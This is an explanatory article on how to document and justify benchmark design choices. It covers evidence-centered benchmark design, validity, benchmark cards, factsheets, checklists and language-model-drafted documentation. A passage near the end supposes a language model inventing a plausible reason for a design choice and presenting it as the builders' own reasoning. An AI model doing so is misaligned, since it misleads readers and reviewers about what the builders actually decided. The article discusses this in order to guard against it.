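# Documenting benchmark design choices: how to record and justify a benchmark's intended use, capabilities, data and metrics

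## What a benchmark worksheet records

A benchmark is a set of test items together with the rules for running them, scoring the responses and combining the scores. Researchers use benchmarks to follow progress in AI, and companies use them to choose a model for a job. The result is usually a number, such as 87 per cent, or a place in a ranking. It depends on many decisions, including which data to include, how to word the instructions, what counts as a right answer and whether to take an average. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that builders often base these decisions on unstated and untested assumptions about what the benchmark measures.

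A benchmark worksheet is a list of open questions about a benchmark's design choices, to be answered in prose. The answers cover who should use the scores and for what, which abilities the benchmark targets, why the builders chose their data and metrics, and what evidence supports each choice. Liu and colleagues work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their worksheet has 20 questions and is part of a framework they call Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD). In 2025 and 2026, other groups introduced benchmark cards and factsheets, which record similar information in fixed fields.

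### Why a score is an inference

A benchmark for grammatical knowledge might include the sentence "their going to the mall." and ask the model whether it contains a mistake. Liu and colleagues use this sentence in their glossary, where they describe a model's detection of the error as a piece of evidence for the belief that the model has grammatical knowledge. They are right to be cautious, because the tester has to infer the model's knowledge from its answer.

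Several other things could have produced the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time. A model that reports a mistake in every sentence would also be right, and would get full marks on a benchmark with no correct sentences. Confusing "their" with "they're" is also one of the best-known mistakes in English, so the model's training text may have included this exact correction many times. Adding more items removes only some of these doubts. The chance of getting ten such answers right by tossing a coin is 1 in 1,024, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But ten items on "their" and "they're" don't test whether the model can find mistakes in verb tense.

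A wrong answer is no easier to interpret. The model may know the rule but fail because of how the instruction is formatted. Or the item itself may be flawed. "Their going to the mall" is a grammatical noun phrase, as in "their going to the mall annoyed her", so answering that it contains no mistake is somewhat defensible.

*Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (Mislevy and Riconscente, 2005) compares this kind of reasoning to a trial for the theft of a red car. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft. The testimony fits the charge, but a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car that day. Reaching a verdict from testimony, or inferring ability from an answer, requires a *warrant*, a general reason why this kind of observation supports that kind of claim.

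Zieky (2014), in *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development*, writes the argument behind a test as "If (X), then (Y) because (Z)", where Z is the warrant. If an applicant to a fire brigade drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within the time limit (X), the applicant has some of the strength and speed that the job demands (Y), because the task reproduces important physical parts of the job (Z). Hardly anyone would dispute that warrant. Zieky points out that an intelligence test in which people recall strings of digits needs a much fuller one, because recalling digits is so far removed from the claim about intelligence. Many benchmarks for language models are more like the digit test, since their scores come from multiple-choice answers or counts of matching words but are used to support claims about reasoning or understanding.

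### Capability, construct and validity

In ECBD, a *capability* is the ability or quality that a benchmark aims to measure, and it usually cannot be observed directly. In measurement theory, the study of how to build and evaluate tests, a *construct* is an unobservable quality, such as reading comprehension or self-esteem, that testers infer from behaviour. A capability is a construct attributed to an *object of evaluation*, ECBD's term for the model, system or person under test.

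*Validity* concerns whether a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. The usual definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American organisations have published together since 1966 and offer free on their page *Open Access files*. They are the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The chapter *Validity* in the 2014 edition defines it as how far theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores when someone proposes to use the test for a particular purpose. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition satisfies everyone, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on a revision of the 2014 edition.

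On this definition, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, not to the test itself, and the chapter calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A mathematics score can be used to place a student in a course, count towards a diploma or inform a college admissions decision, and each use needs its own evidence. The same is true of the grammar benchmark. A publisher looking for a proofreading tool uses the score to predict how many mistakes the tool will catch in manuscripts. A linguist comparing models with children uses it to infer which rules a model has learned. A study that supports the publisher's interpretation may therefore be of no help to the linguist.

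The chapter describes two ways a score can mislead. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test misses important parts of the construct. For example, a grammar test with ten items on one spelling confusion would miss most of grammar. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something outside the construct affects the scores. If a model loses marks because it handles a certain prompt format badly, the score partly measures how well it copes with that format.

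*Validity evidence* is any study, expert judgment or theory that helps show that a design choice supports or harms the intended reading. The *Standards* chapter sorts this evidence by source: the content of the test, how test takers arrive at their responses, the relations among items, the relation of scores to other measures, and the consequences of testing. For the grammar benchmark, linguists could judge whether the items cover the main kinds of mistake, and experimenters could check whether the models that detect mistakes best also correct them best.

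The chapter treats all this as evidence for one thing, validity, and drops older labels such as "content validity", though the ECBD worksheet still uses that label in one question. More importantly, the worksheet is consistent with the principle in *Validity* that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence on the other parts. Excellent grammar items do not make up for a bad scoring rule, which is why the worksheet returns to evidence at every stage of the design.

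### What a datasheet leaves open

AI researchers already had a form for documenting data, the datasheet proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions for dataset creators fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

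The motivation questions cover why a dataset's creators made it, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Under composition, the creators report what the instances are, how many there are, whether they form a representative sample of a larger set, what labels they have, and any known errors. The collection questions cover who collected the data, how, over what period, and for what pay, as well as whether the people in the data knew and consented.

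Suppose the grammar items came from 500 sentences in language learners' essays, in which two teachers had marked the mistakes. A good datasheet would record the source of the essays, their dates, the learners' consent and the teachers' pay. But its reader still would not know whether spotting mistakes in learners' essays is evidence that a language model knows grammar.

Even a careful datasheet leaves this gap, because a dataset has no score by itself. A benchmark adds an instruction, a rule for right answers and a way of combining the results into a score. Two benchmarks could use the same 500 sentences, with the same datasheet, but one might count the mistakes that a model flags while the other has the model guess each writer's first language. Gebru and colleagues do not intend a datasheet to demonstrate construct validity, though they say it may contain enough information to expose a lack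 of it. For example, if the answers on composition show that all 500 sentences contain a mistake, a reader can work out that always answering "yes" to "Does this sentence contain a mistake?" would earn full marks.

The worksheet concerns validity and does not replace the datasheet. Liu and colleagues list other things that an assessment of a benchmark should cover, including whether the people who produced the data consented to its use, whether items reveal personal information, and whether repeating the measurement would give the same result.

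### From school exams to benchmarks

ECBD is based on evidence-centered design (ECD), a way of building educational tests. Zieky traces ECD to the 1990s at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, where Russell Almond, Robert Mislevy and Linda Steinberg did most of the work. ECBD draws on the account of ECD in Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond (2003), *On the Structure of Educational Assessments*. That account starts from the problem of the grammar item: testers observe what students say, do or make in a few particular circumstances, and try to infer what the students know or can do more generally.

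In ECD, designers first identify the decisions that the results will inform, then work out which tasks and scoring procedures could supply evidence for those decisions (Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy, 2002, *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems*). Zieky, who worked in test development at Educational Testing Service when ECD was introduced there, sees it as a way to formalise and document what good test developers had always tried to do.

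The full method has five layers, from the study of a subject to the delivery of the finished test. Liu and colleagues borrow from the middle layer, the conceptual assessment framework, in which designers turn their argument into specifications called models. Almond and colleagues list six models. ECBD adapts five and leaves out the delivery model, which holds constraints on the whole test, such as security.

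| ECD model | What designers settle for an exam | ECBD module | What builders settle for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | The knowledge and skills to measure | Capability | The capabilities to measure, and their connection to the intended use |
| Task | The pool of questions that draw out responses | Content | The pool of available test items |
| Presentation | How a question reaches the student, down to font size and the teacher's instructions | Adaptation | How testers instruct or prepare a model, for example by prompting or fine-tuning |
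| Assembly | Which questions from the pool the student answers, and whether they are enough | Assembly | Which items from the pool the benchmark uses, and whether they are enough |
| Evidence | How to score one answer, and how to combine the scores | Evidence | How to score one response, and how to combine the scores |

Liu and colleagues change some of the names only to prevent confusion. They write "module" because "model" in NLP normally means the system under test, and "content" because "task" means a whole category of problems, such as question answering. The change from "presentation" to "adaptation" reflects a more substantial difference. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, changes the test taker before the test begins, whereas small print may slow a student down but doesn't change what the student knows. If one team fine-tunes a model and another only prompts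 it, their scores on the same benchmark may measure rather different things. The purpose is still the same as in the classroom, which is to set test conditions that suit every object of evaluation and put none at a disadvantage.

The evidence module has two parts. *Evidence extraction* covers each single response, and *evidence accumulation* covers the set of responses. Almond and colleagues use a test of Chinese reading and writing to show why it is useful to keep them separate. For a selection exam, it is enough to mark each response right or wrong and update one estimate of overall proficiency. A tutoring program can reuse much of the same material, but its designers also want to know what kind of mistake the learner made, such as confusing two tones or two characters that share a component. They keep a running estimate for each of several skills. The purpose of the test separately affects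 what counts as evidence in a response and how evidence is combined across responses.

According to Zieky, ECD helps least with established tests, where developers write new questions much like the old ones, and most with constructs that nobody has measured before. Many claims about language models seem to involve such new constructs, which is a reason to expect some benefit, though Zieky was writing about exams. The difficulties also came before the benefits. Test developers complained about writing down what "everybody knows" and needed several years to become comfortable with the method.

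### The 20 questions

The worksheet starts with two unnumbered fields. One records the benchmark's name and the documents used to answer the questions, and the other records who is filling in the form and their connection to the benchmark. The first two questions cover intended use. The other 18 include three for each of the capability, content, adaptation and assembly modules, and three for each half of the evidence module. The table lists the questions in shortened form.

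| Part | Describe | Justify | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Q1: Who or what is the benchmark meant to test? Q2: Who should use the results, and how? | – | – |
| Capability | Q3: Which capabilities does the benchmark target, and how do its builders define each one, for what context? | Q4: How do the capabilities relate to the intended use, and could the objects of evaluation possess them at all? | Q5: What evidence backs the choice and the definitions? |
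| Content | Q6: What are the test items like, and which capabilities does each one target? | Q7: How does each item draw out evidence about its targets? | Q8: What evidence shows that the items capture those capabilities? |
| Adaptation | Q9: How do testers prepare or instruct the objects of evaluation? | Q10: Why does this suit all of them? | Q11: What evidence backs the method? |
| Assembly | Q12: How many items does the benchmark use, and what guides the selection? | Q13: Why does the selection yield enough evidence on every capability? | Q14: What evidence backs the method of selection? |
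| Evidence extraction | Q15: Which responses do testers record, and how do they turn each one into evidence? | Q16: Why does that evidence reflect the capabilities? | Q17: What evidence backs the method of scoring? |
| Evidence accumulation | Q18: How do testers combine the evidence across items? | Q19: Why does the combined result reflect the capabilities? | Q20: What evidence backs the method of combining? |

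Respondents only have to describe the intended use. They first give reasons in Question 4, where they connect the capabilities to the use. The second half of that question guards against definitions that a model could not meet. For example, a model that takes in only text cannot hear intonation, so it could never meet a definition of "understanding speech" that includes intonation. In two optional follow-ups to Question 3, respondents explain how the builders' definition differs from other definitions of the same capability and how the capability differs from related ones. For the grammar benchmark, answering the second follow-up would require deciding whether knowing grammar includes being able to correct a faulty sentence.

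The answers also depend on one another. If the grammar benchmark's intended use changes from linguistic research to choosing a proofreading tool, the items under Question 6 should resemble manuscripts, and the total under Question 18 should perhaps give more weight to frequent mistakes. Liu and colleagues stress that the worksheet is not a checklist and that nobody has to answer every question perfectly.

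### Describe, justify and support

On a poster for the paper, Liu and colleagues summarize the worksheet's three column headings as what the builders decided, why they decided it, and what shows that the decision works. The headings are easy to confuse, but a single metric is enough to illustrate the differences.

Suppose a benchmark measures whether models write accurate summaries of news articles, and its builders score each summary with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a model's summary shares with a human-written reference summary. To *describe* this choice under Question 15, the builders name the metric and give the details another team would need to repeat the scoring, such as how many reference summaries each article has, how the software treats punctuation, and whether the score is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the model's summary.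 A reader can then recompute every score but doesn't yet have a reason to think a higher score means a more accurate summary.

In Question 16, the builders justify their choice of ROUGE-2 by explaining how it relates to accuracy. The human writer's summary states the main facts of the article, and a model that states the same facts will often use the same word pairs, so the overlap should rise with accuracy. It is not enough to answer that ROUGE-2 is the standard metric for summaries, because that explains why the builders picked it but not whether it measures accuracy. Liu and colleagues found answers of this kind in published benchmarks.

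Stated that way, the justification is a hypothesis that can be tested against counterexamples. For example, the reference "the council approved the new budget" contains five word pairs. The summary "the council rejected the new budget" shares three of them and scores 0.6, although it reverses the meaning. The summary "Councillors passed this year's spending plan" is accurate but scores zero because it shares none.

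To *support* the choice under Question 17, the builders need evidence that the hypothesis holds well enough for their purpose. They could have people rate the accuracy of several hundred summaries from different models, without showing them the ROUGE-2 scores, and then calculate how closely the ratings and scores agree. Liu and colleagues mention such comparisons as possible validity evidence in some cases, but caution that they assume the human judgments are correct. Close agreement would be a good sign, but it would not show how well the metric handles reversed facts if the sample contained few of them, so the builders should test a batch of those separately. If agreement were poor, the builders would need to choose a different metric or make a smaller claim, for instance that the benchmark measures resemblance to a reference summary.

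The builders can also cite evidence from earlier studies, though Liu and colleagues warn that a method that is well justified in one setting may not suit another where the capability is defined differently. If no one has run such a study, the builders can say so under Question 17. Readers then know that only the argument under Question 16 supports the step from word pairs to accuracy.

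## Choosing a form and deciding who fills it in

A team can document its benchmark with the 20-question worksheet or with one of the shorter forms that other researchers have proposed since 2024. Some of these researchers have had language models fill in the forms. The shorter forms save work mainly by leaving out reasons and evidence, so the best choice depends on who will read the answers and what they need to decide.

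### Three forms compared

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024), published in the 2025 proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes a card with 30 fields. They fall into six groups: basic details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal considerations. Most entries are a phrase or a sentence long, and benchmark authors can skip fields that do not apply.

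*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that a team at Meta designed for a wider range of evaluations. Its 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, are divided into five sections that cover who made the evaluation and when, what it evaluates, how its data are structured, how it works, and how reliable it is. Whoever fills it in states who or what judges the responses, such as a person, a program that runs code, or another language model. They also state the evaluation's purpose, such as guiding development, choosing between models, deciding on deployment, or doing research. These purposes can conflict, because developers want fast results and detailed information about errors, while people deciding whether to release a system need to find rare but serious failures.

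| | ECBD worksheet | BenchmarkCards | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes: which systems to test, who should use the results, and how (Q1–Q2) | Yes: fields for goal, audience and tasks | Partly: four broad types of purpose |
| Out-of-scope uses | No separate question | Yes: a field of its own | Under "known limitations" on the example cards |
| Definition of the capability | Yes (Q3) | No | The example cards name capabilities without defining them |
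| Reasons for data and metrics | Yes (Q7, Q16, Q19) | No | None on the example cards |
| Validity evidence | Yes, for every module (Q5, Q8, Q11, Q14, Q17, Q20) | Partly: a "validation" field for quality checks | Yes: an entry on how the makers validated the measurement |

Respondents can easily fill the worksheet's gap by adding unsuitable uses to their answer to Question 2, but the gaps in BenchmarkCards are harder to work around. One of the example cards describes BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering. The card gives BBQ's goal as measuring social biases and defines its bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that align with a social bias. A reader learns how to calculate the score, but the card has no field for what BBQ's builders count as a social bias or why these questions are a good way to detect it, though the builders may well have explained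 both in their paper.

The validation field can also give a false impression of evidence. Another example card covers RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how readily a model continues a prompt with toxic text and scores the toxicity with an automatic classifier called Perspective API. The validation entry, "Toxicity evaluation via Perspective API", just repeats the name of the scoring tool and gives no evidence that the tool recognises toxic text. The card lists the real concern, the benchmark's heavy reliance on a classifier that can make mistakes, under limitations.

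Entries on validation in Eval Factsheets vary just as much. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which GPT-4 judges the answers, Bordes and colleagues report that GPT-4 agrees with human preferences 80 per cent of the time, which is evidence that the scoring method is valid. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they report that people reach 94.9 per cent accuracy with five guesses per image. This shows that people can do the task, but it is weak evidence that a model with a high score has the "visual understanding" that the card lists as one of the things tested.

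### Which form suits which reader

The ECBD worksheet is the best of the three for designers who have not started building. It starts with the use and the capability, and designers can answer most of its questions before they collect any data. If the team behind the grammar benchmark cannot explain, under Question 7, how its items would reveal whether a model understands verb tense, the team can simply write different ones. A benchmark card would be little help at this stage, because many of its fields, such as dataset size, baseline results and licence, describe a finished product.

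Someone choosing among twenty existing benchmarks can compare them more easily with cards than with completed worksheets, because cards are quicker to read and put the same facts in the same place. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a social media company that wants to reduce offensive output and a researcher auditing a question-answering system for bias. Both might search for benchmarks of "harm", but the cards would show that RealToxicityPrompts suits the company and BBQ suits the researcher. Eval Factsheets also record practical constraints, such as what access to a model an evaluation needs, so a company that can only see a model's outputs can rule out any evaluation that requires its weights. Once the user has a shortlist of two or three, the reasons behind each benchmark's design matter more, and it is worth looking for a worksheet or filling one in.

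Reviewers should use the worksheet's "justify" and "support" questions, because a well-described benchmark can still fail them. A reviewer working from a card may not notice a missing reason, since the card has no field for one.

Builders can also combine the forms. They could keep a worksheet while they design the benchmark, copy the descriptive answers onto a card at release, and link the two. Bordes and colleagues intend their factsheets to work alongside datasheets and model cards, so that many model cards can refer to a single factsheet.

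### HOW2BENCH, a checklist for code

The writers of a checklist have already decided what good practice is, so the respondent only has to confirm having followed it. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents HOW2BENCH, a checklist of 55 criteria for benchmarks that test language models on computer code. It has 4 criteria for design, 19 for construction, 12 for evaluation, 10 for the analysis of results and 10 for release. Each criterion has one to three stars for importance, so a team short of time can see what to do first.

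HOW2BENCH covers only code benchmarks, so it can list faults common in that field, such as poor test coverage. Many code benchmarks judge a model's program by running tests on it, and coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests run. If no test includes an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists can still pass. Someone filling in the ECBD worksheet would have to think of this problem unprompted. Many builders apparently do not. Cao and colleagues surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that only 15.9 per cent explicitly considered and reported coverage.

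Some of their other figures look even worse: 67.1 per cent of the benchmarks did not remove duplicate items or did not mention doing so, and 79.8 per cent did not deal with contamination, the risk that test items were in a model's training data. But the annotators counted a step as not done unless the paper explicitly reported it, so a team that removed duplicates without writing it down would count among the 67.1 per cent. These figures are probably better evidence of what builders documented than of what they did.

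A tick is also weak evidence of quality. The builders of the grammar benchmark could truthfully confirm that people had checked every item, even if the checkers looked only for typing errors and not at whether the items covered grammar. A checklist and a worksheet work best together, the checklist to catch known mistakes and the worksheet to set out the argument for the benchmark. Cao and colleagues do not expect anyone to meet all 55 criteria, and they want teams to be open about their trade-offs.

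### What NeurIPS and official guidance require

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets" and declared evaluation an object of scientific study in its own right. In the call for papers, it expects authors to explain the role their contribution plays in evaluation: "what claims it supports, under what assumptions, and what limitations apply". This is close to what the ECBD worksheet covers under intended use and justification. However, authors can explain this in any form within the paper and do not have to submit a worksheet or benchmark card.

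The rules for datasets are stricter. Authors must submit a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require Croissant's core fields and a minimal set of "Responsible AI" fields, which cover limitations, known biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. NeurIPS also provides an online form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, where authors describe the tasks their dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which they expect it to fail.

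NeurIPS enforces these rules. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned authors in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the review process would flag any dataset submission without the Responsible AI fields. According to the reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS rejected papers before review if they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file, and it may do the same to papers with placeholder text in the fields. Reviewers get an automated report of which fields are present, but they have to judge the contents themselves, and this track forbids them to use language models in reviewing.

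Reviewers of a new benchmark also assess its task design, item selection and evaluation setup, and whether another team could run it from the paper alone. The call requires code if the main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmark suite. The reviewing guidelines are slightly more lenient on benchmark papers. They strongly encourage code but let authors justify its absence.

These are real incentives, which few other documentation schemes have. But the mandatory fields describe a dataset, so like a datasheet, they don't require an explanation of why a score supports a claim about a capability. That explanation depends on what the authors choose to write and how hard the reviewers press them.

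Governments have also begun to write guidance. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an initial public draft, and at that stage it places no obligation on benchmark makers.

### Creators and the cost of forms

A benchmark's creator, its current custodian, a user or a third party can fill in the ECBD worksheet. Creators are the obvious choice because they know which data they rejected, what went wrong in the pilot and why they settled on a metric. But they also want their benchmark to succeed, so if they write the answers after release, they may be tempted to invent a respectable reason for a choice they made for convenience. Writing each answer when they make the decision reduces that temptation and records the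 reason while they remember it best.

Many benchmark creators will not fill in the form voluntarily, if model cards are a guide. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) cites a large analysis in which model developers usually filled in the description and the training procedure but often left evaluation, limitations and risks blank. It also cites Rao and colleagues (2025), who found that only 14 per cent of model cards mentioned risks and that 96 per cent of those were identical. Copying a standard paragraph is the easiest way to fill a field, but readers learn almost nothing from it.

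The work involved is a large part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms take a lot of thought and repeat work teams have already done for other documents, and they note that few people have adopted this kind of documentation. Liu and colleagues concede that following ECBD could take a lot of resources and might even discourage people from making new benchmarks. They have in mind both recording design choices and checking them, which take very different amounts of work. Writing down which metric a benchmark uses takes minutes, but finding out whether the metric works may take hundreds of human ratings, and redesigning the form won't reduce that work.

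Cao and colleagues' survey of 49 researchers in AI and software engineering suggests that lack of time is only part of the explanation. All 49 agreed that a checklist would improve benchmarks, and more than 80 per cent considered 47 of the 55 criteria important. Yet 16 per cent did not know that noise should be removed from benchmark data, and half of these had already published a paper on building a benchmark. More than 40 per cent thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in experiments, although these can change the results. Other researchers knew what they should do but had skipped it for lack of time. A form can alert researchers to steps they don't know about or consider unimportant, but those who skip steps they know they should take need more time or a stronger incentive, such as a conference that rejects incomplete submissions.

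### What outsiders can get wrong

Third parties have no stake in the benchmark's reputation and can document old benchmarks whose creators have moved on, but they need to be careful. When Liu and colleagues applied their worksheet to three existing benchmarks, one of them read each benchmark's paper, then reread it while filling in the answers. At least two others checked the answers against the paper, and the group discussed anything unclear. They used only the papers, which suited their aim of studying what creators report, but they would have missed anything that appeared only on a website or in the code. They acknowledge that they may still have misread some passages.

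The example card for MT-Bench in *Eval Factsheets* shows what such a mistake can look like. Bordes and colleagues list the benchmark's size as 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, but they describe its design as dynamic, a "continuous arena with periodic updates". The card also mentions a public leaderboard with weekly updates. Yet they define a fixed set of questions as static and use "dynamic" for evaluations that generate or refresh their data.

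They probably mixed up two projects. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in a 2023 paper whose title also names Chatbot Arena, a separate platform on which people continually compare models. The card lists Chatbot Arena as a similar benchmark. The error could mislead a user who worries that models have memorised the test. Regular updates would ease that worry, but MT-Bench has 80 fixed public questions, and the card's limitations section says that such a small set may allow memorisation.

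The ImageNet card has a similar mismatch. Its development, validation and test sets add up to 1.35 million images, but its size entry gives 14 million. The smaller sets probably belong to the ImageNet competition, which the card again lists as a separate benchmark. A reader could catch both problems by comparing the entries on a single card, without opening the original papers, so checking that the entries agree is a good first step in reviewing a completed form.

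### Drafts by a language model

Language models can draft documentation in seconds, without the fatigue a person may feel when filling in many fields. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites CardGen, an earlier system that writes model and data cards from repositories and papers, as evidence that automatic drafting can make documentation more complete. It is harder to establish whether the entries are correct.

Sokol and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to draft 100 benchmark cards from published papers. They instructed the model to include only information clearly stated in the text, to write "N/A" for anything missing, and not to guess. They then emailed the benchmarks' authors and invited them to point out anything inaccurate, missing or unnecessary.

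They received 25 responses. Most respondents praised the format. Ten authors said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification, such as an updated web link, and the other 15 had more to correct or add. Sokol and colleagues nevertheless conclude that authors "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy.

Authors corrected simple facts, such as the address of the code repository or the size of the dataset, and details of the method, including which classifier the builders had used and whether they had tested the benchmark with adversarial examples. They also corrected entries on where the data came from and whether people or models had labelled them. Some wanted the card to include their main findings or the benchmark's unusual features. Sokol and colleagues do not count each kind of error, and authors who spotted a mistake may have been more likely to reply, so the survey does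 not give a reliable error rate.

Some authors complained that the risks on their card did not apply to their benchmark. According to the template, gpt-4o-mini generates the risk categories itself, so for this field it had to go beyond the paper despite the general instruction not to guess.

Models from late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini and would probably make fewer factual errors, but the survey still shows which entries to check first: links, sizes, who did the labelling, and anything the model had to infer.

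### How Auto-BenchmarkCard checks its drafts

Hofmann and colleagues, at IBM, built Auto-BenchmarkCard, a three-phase system that fills in Sokol and colleagues' template and then checks the result against its sources.

In the first phase, extraction, the user enters the name of a benchmark and the system looks it up in the catalogue of Unitxt, a software library for preparing evaluations. The catalogue entry links to related entries on metrics and prompt templates, to the benchmark's paper, and to its page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The system collects the information from that page and converts the paper into plain text that a language model can process.

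In the second phase, composition, a language model writes the card from all this material. A separate tool then compares the card with a list of known AI risks and adds the ones that seem relevant.

The third phase is validation. A language model splits the card into small statements that can each be true or false on their own. For the grammar benchmark, these might include "The benchmark contains 600 sentences" and "Two teachers marked the mistakes". For each statement, the system searches the collected sources by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and a language model ranks the passages by relevance. A tool called FactReasoner then compares the statement with the top-ranked passages and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the sources support the statement, a score near 0 means they contradict it, and a score of about 0.5 means they are inconclusive. If the paper reports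 500 sentences, for example, the first statement should score close to 0.

The system flags statements with low scores. It can then have a language model rewrite the field using only the relevant passages, or send the field to a person for correction.

This is more careful than a single prompt, but Hofmann and colleagues do not report how accurate the finished cards are or how many errors the checking step catches. They do describe a weakness in the design. The check looks for false statements, so it misses true ones that leave out the main point. If a paper says that a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only "Portuguese" as the language would pass the check because the sources support it, yet it would badly mislead the reader.

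The checker might also miss a mix-up like the one on the MT-Bench card. If a paper discusses two projects, a search for "continuous arena" could find a passage about a continuous arena, and the checker would have to notice that the passage describes the other project.

### Reasons nobody wrote down

Better models and better checks should reduce all of these errors, because the sources contain the correct answers. The number of items is in the data files, the metric is in the code, and the paper usually describes both. A language model that reads these sources accurately can answer most of the worksheet's "describe" questions.

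The reason for a design choice leaves no such trace unless someone records it. Imagine that the builders of the grammar benchmark chose yes-or-no questions because they were cheap to mark, and that their paper mentions only the format. A language model answering Question 7 could write that yes-or-no questions separate the ability to notice a mistake from the ability to explain it. That argument is sensible and might even be a good defence of the design, but the builders never considered it. If the model presents it as their reasoning, readers will believe that the builders weighed the alternatives when they considered only the cost. Even a careful reader of the paper could not detect the error, because many different reasons are consistent with the same text.

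Auto-BenchmarkCard's fact-checker would be of limited use against an invented reason. The paper neither supports nor contradicts the reason, so the reason's score should be around 0.5. Rewriting the field would not help, because the paper has no relevant passage to draw on. Reuel and colleagues faced the same limit in a project that combines benchmark cards with test results. They left out decisions made along the way, such as pilot runs, and included only items likely to appear in published documents.

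A language model's argument can still be useful if the form identifies it as the model's. Who wrote the argument does not affect whether yes-or-no questions reveal grammatical knowledge, so a reviewer can treat it as a hypothesis to test. If nobody has compared the scores with expert ratings, a model cannot report the result of that comparison. It could perhaps help to run one, but the form should then present the result as new evidence, with its own date and author.

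When a model finds no reason in the sources, it should answer "N/A", but readers then cannot tell whether the builders had no reason or did not publish it. Only the builders can say which. Sokol and colleagues were already writing to benchmark authors to check their drafts, and such emails could easily include a question about why they chose the metric.

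## Stating the intended use

The first two questions of the ECBD worksheet cover which systems a benchmark is for, who should use its results, and what those people should conclude or decide. Builders should answer them before writing any test items. Liu and colleagues warn that builders who skip this step may choose data and metrics out of convenience or habit, and end up with a benchmark that serves no particular purpose. Other people may then run it on systems it does not suit, or misread the scores.

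The builders of well-known benchmarks have often been vague about intended use. Liu and colleagues examined the papers on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding datasets) and HELM (a much larger suite of tests for language models). They found little in any of the three about who the intended users were or how those users should interpret the results.

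### Which systems the benchmark tests

"Language models" is usually too broad an answer to Question 1. The grammar benchmark, for example, only works with models that follow written instructions. A model trained purely to continue text might respond to "Does this sentence contain a mistake?" with another question, and it would score badly even if it knew grammar well. The builders should state which abilities they take for granted, such as reading English and following a one-line instruction. If people take the test too, the worksheet's guidance suggests adding their demographic details. Comparing models with ten-year-olds supports different conclusions from comparing them with university students.

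Builders also need to decide which components count as part of the system. A proofreading tool may consist of a language model, instructions, a dictionary and a publisher's style guide. A score for the model alone may not reliably predict how the whole tool performs, and even the tool's score may be a poor guide to how well an editor works with it.

### Four purposes that pull in different directions

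Question 2 covers the users and what they do with the results. The use can be closely tied to an application, as when a hospital decides whether to adopt software that summarises medical records. It can also be purely scientific, as in Liu and colleagues' example of comparing the linguistic abilities of models and humans. A research team doesn't need to invent a commercial application, but it should state what conclusion the scores are meant to support.

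Bordes and colleagues distinguish four purposes: development, selection, deployment and research. These are a useful starting point because each would lead to a different grammar benchmark.

A team developing a model might run the benchmark after every training change, perhaps several times a day, so it needs a small set of items that runs quickly. The items also need to be labelled by type of mistake, because the team cares much less about the overall score than about whether, for example, verb tense has improved while apostrophes have got worse.

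A publisher selecting a proofreading tool needs an overall comparison. All the tools have to work under the same conditions on text that resembles the publisher's manuscripts, and the test needs enough items to tell them apart. If a tool scores 80 per cent on 500 sentences, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a two-point lead over a competitor could easily be luck.

Suppose the publisher then considers using the tool without a human editor. A rare mistake, such as deleting "not" from a dosage instruction, could now matter more than average performance. If the tool makes that mistake once in 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 500 has only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. The builders would have to write sentences that test for dangerous mistakes, but if they mixed many of these into the main set, the average score would no longer predict everyday performance.

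A linguist doing research may want pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The key to the cabinets is lost" and "The key to the cabinets are lost". Such pairs isolate one grammatical rule very well, but a set made up entirely of them would look nothing like a manuscript.

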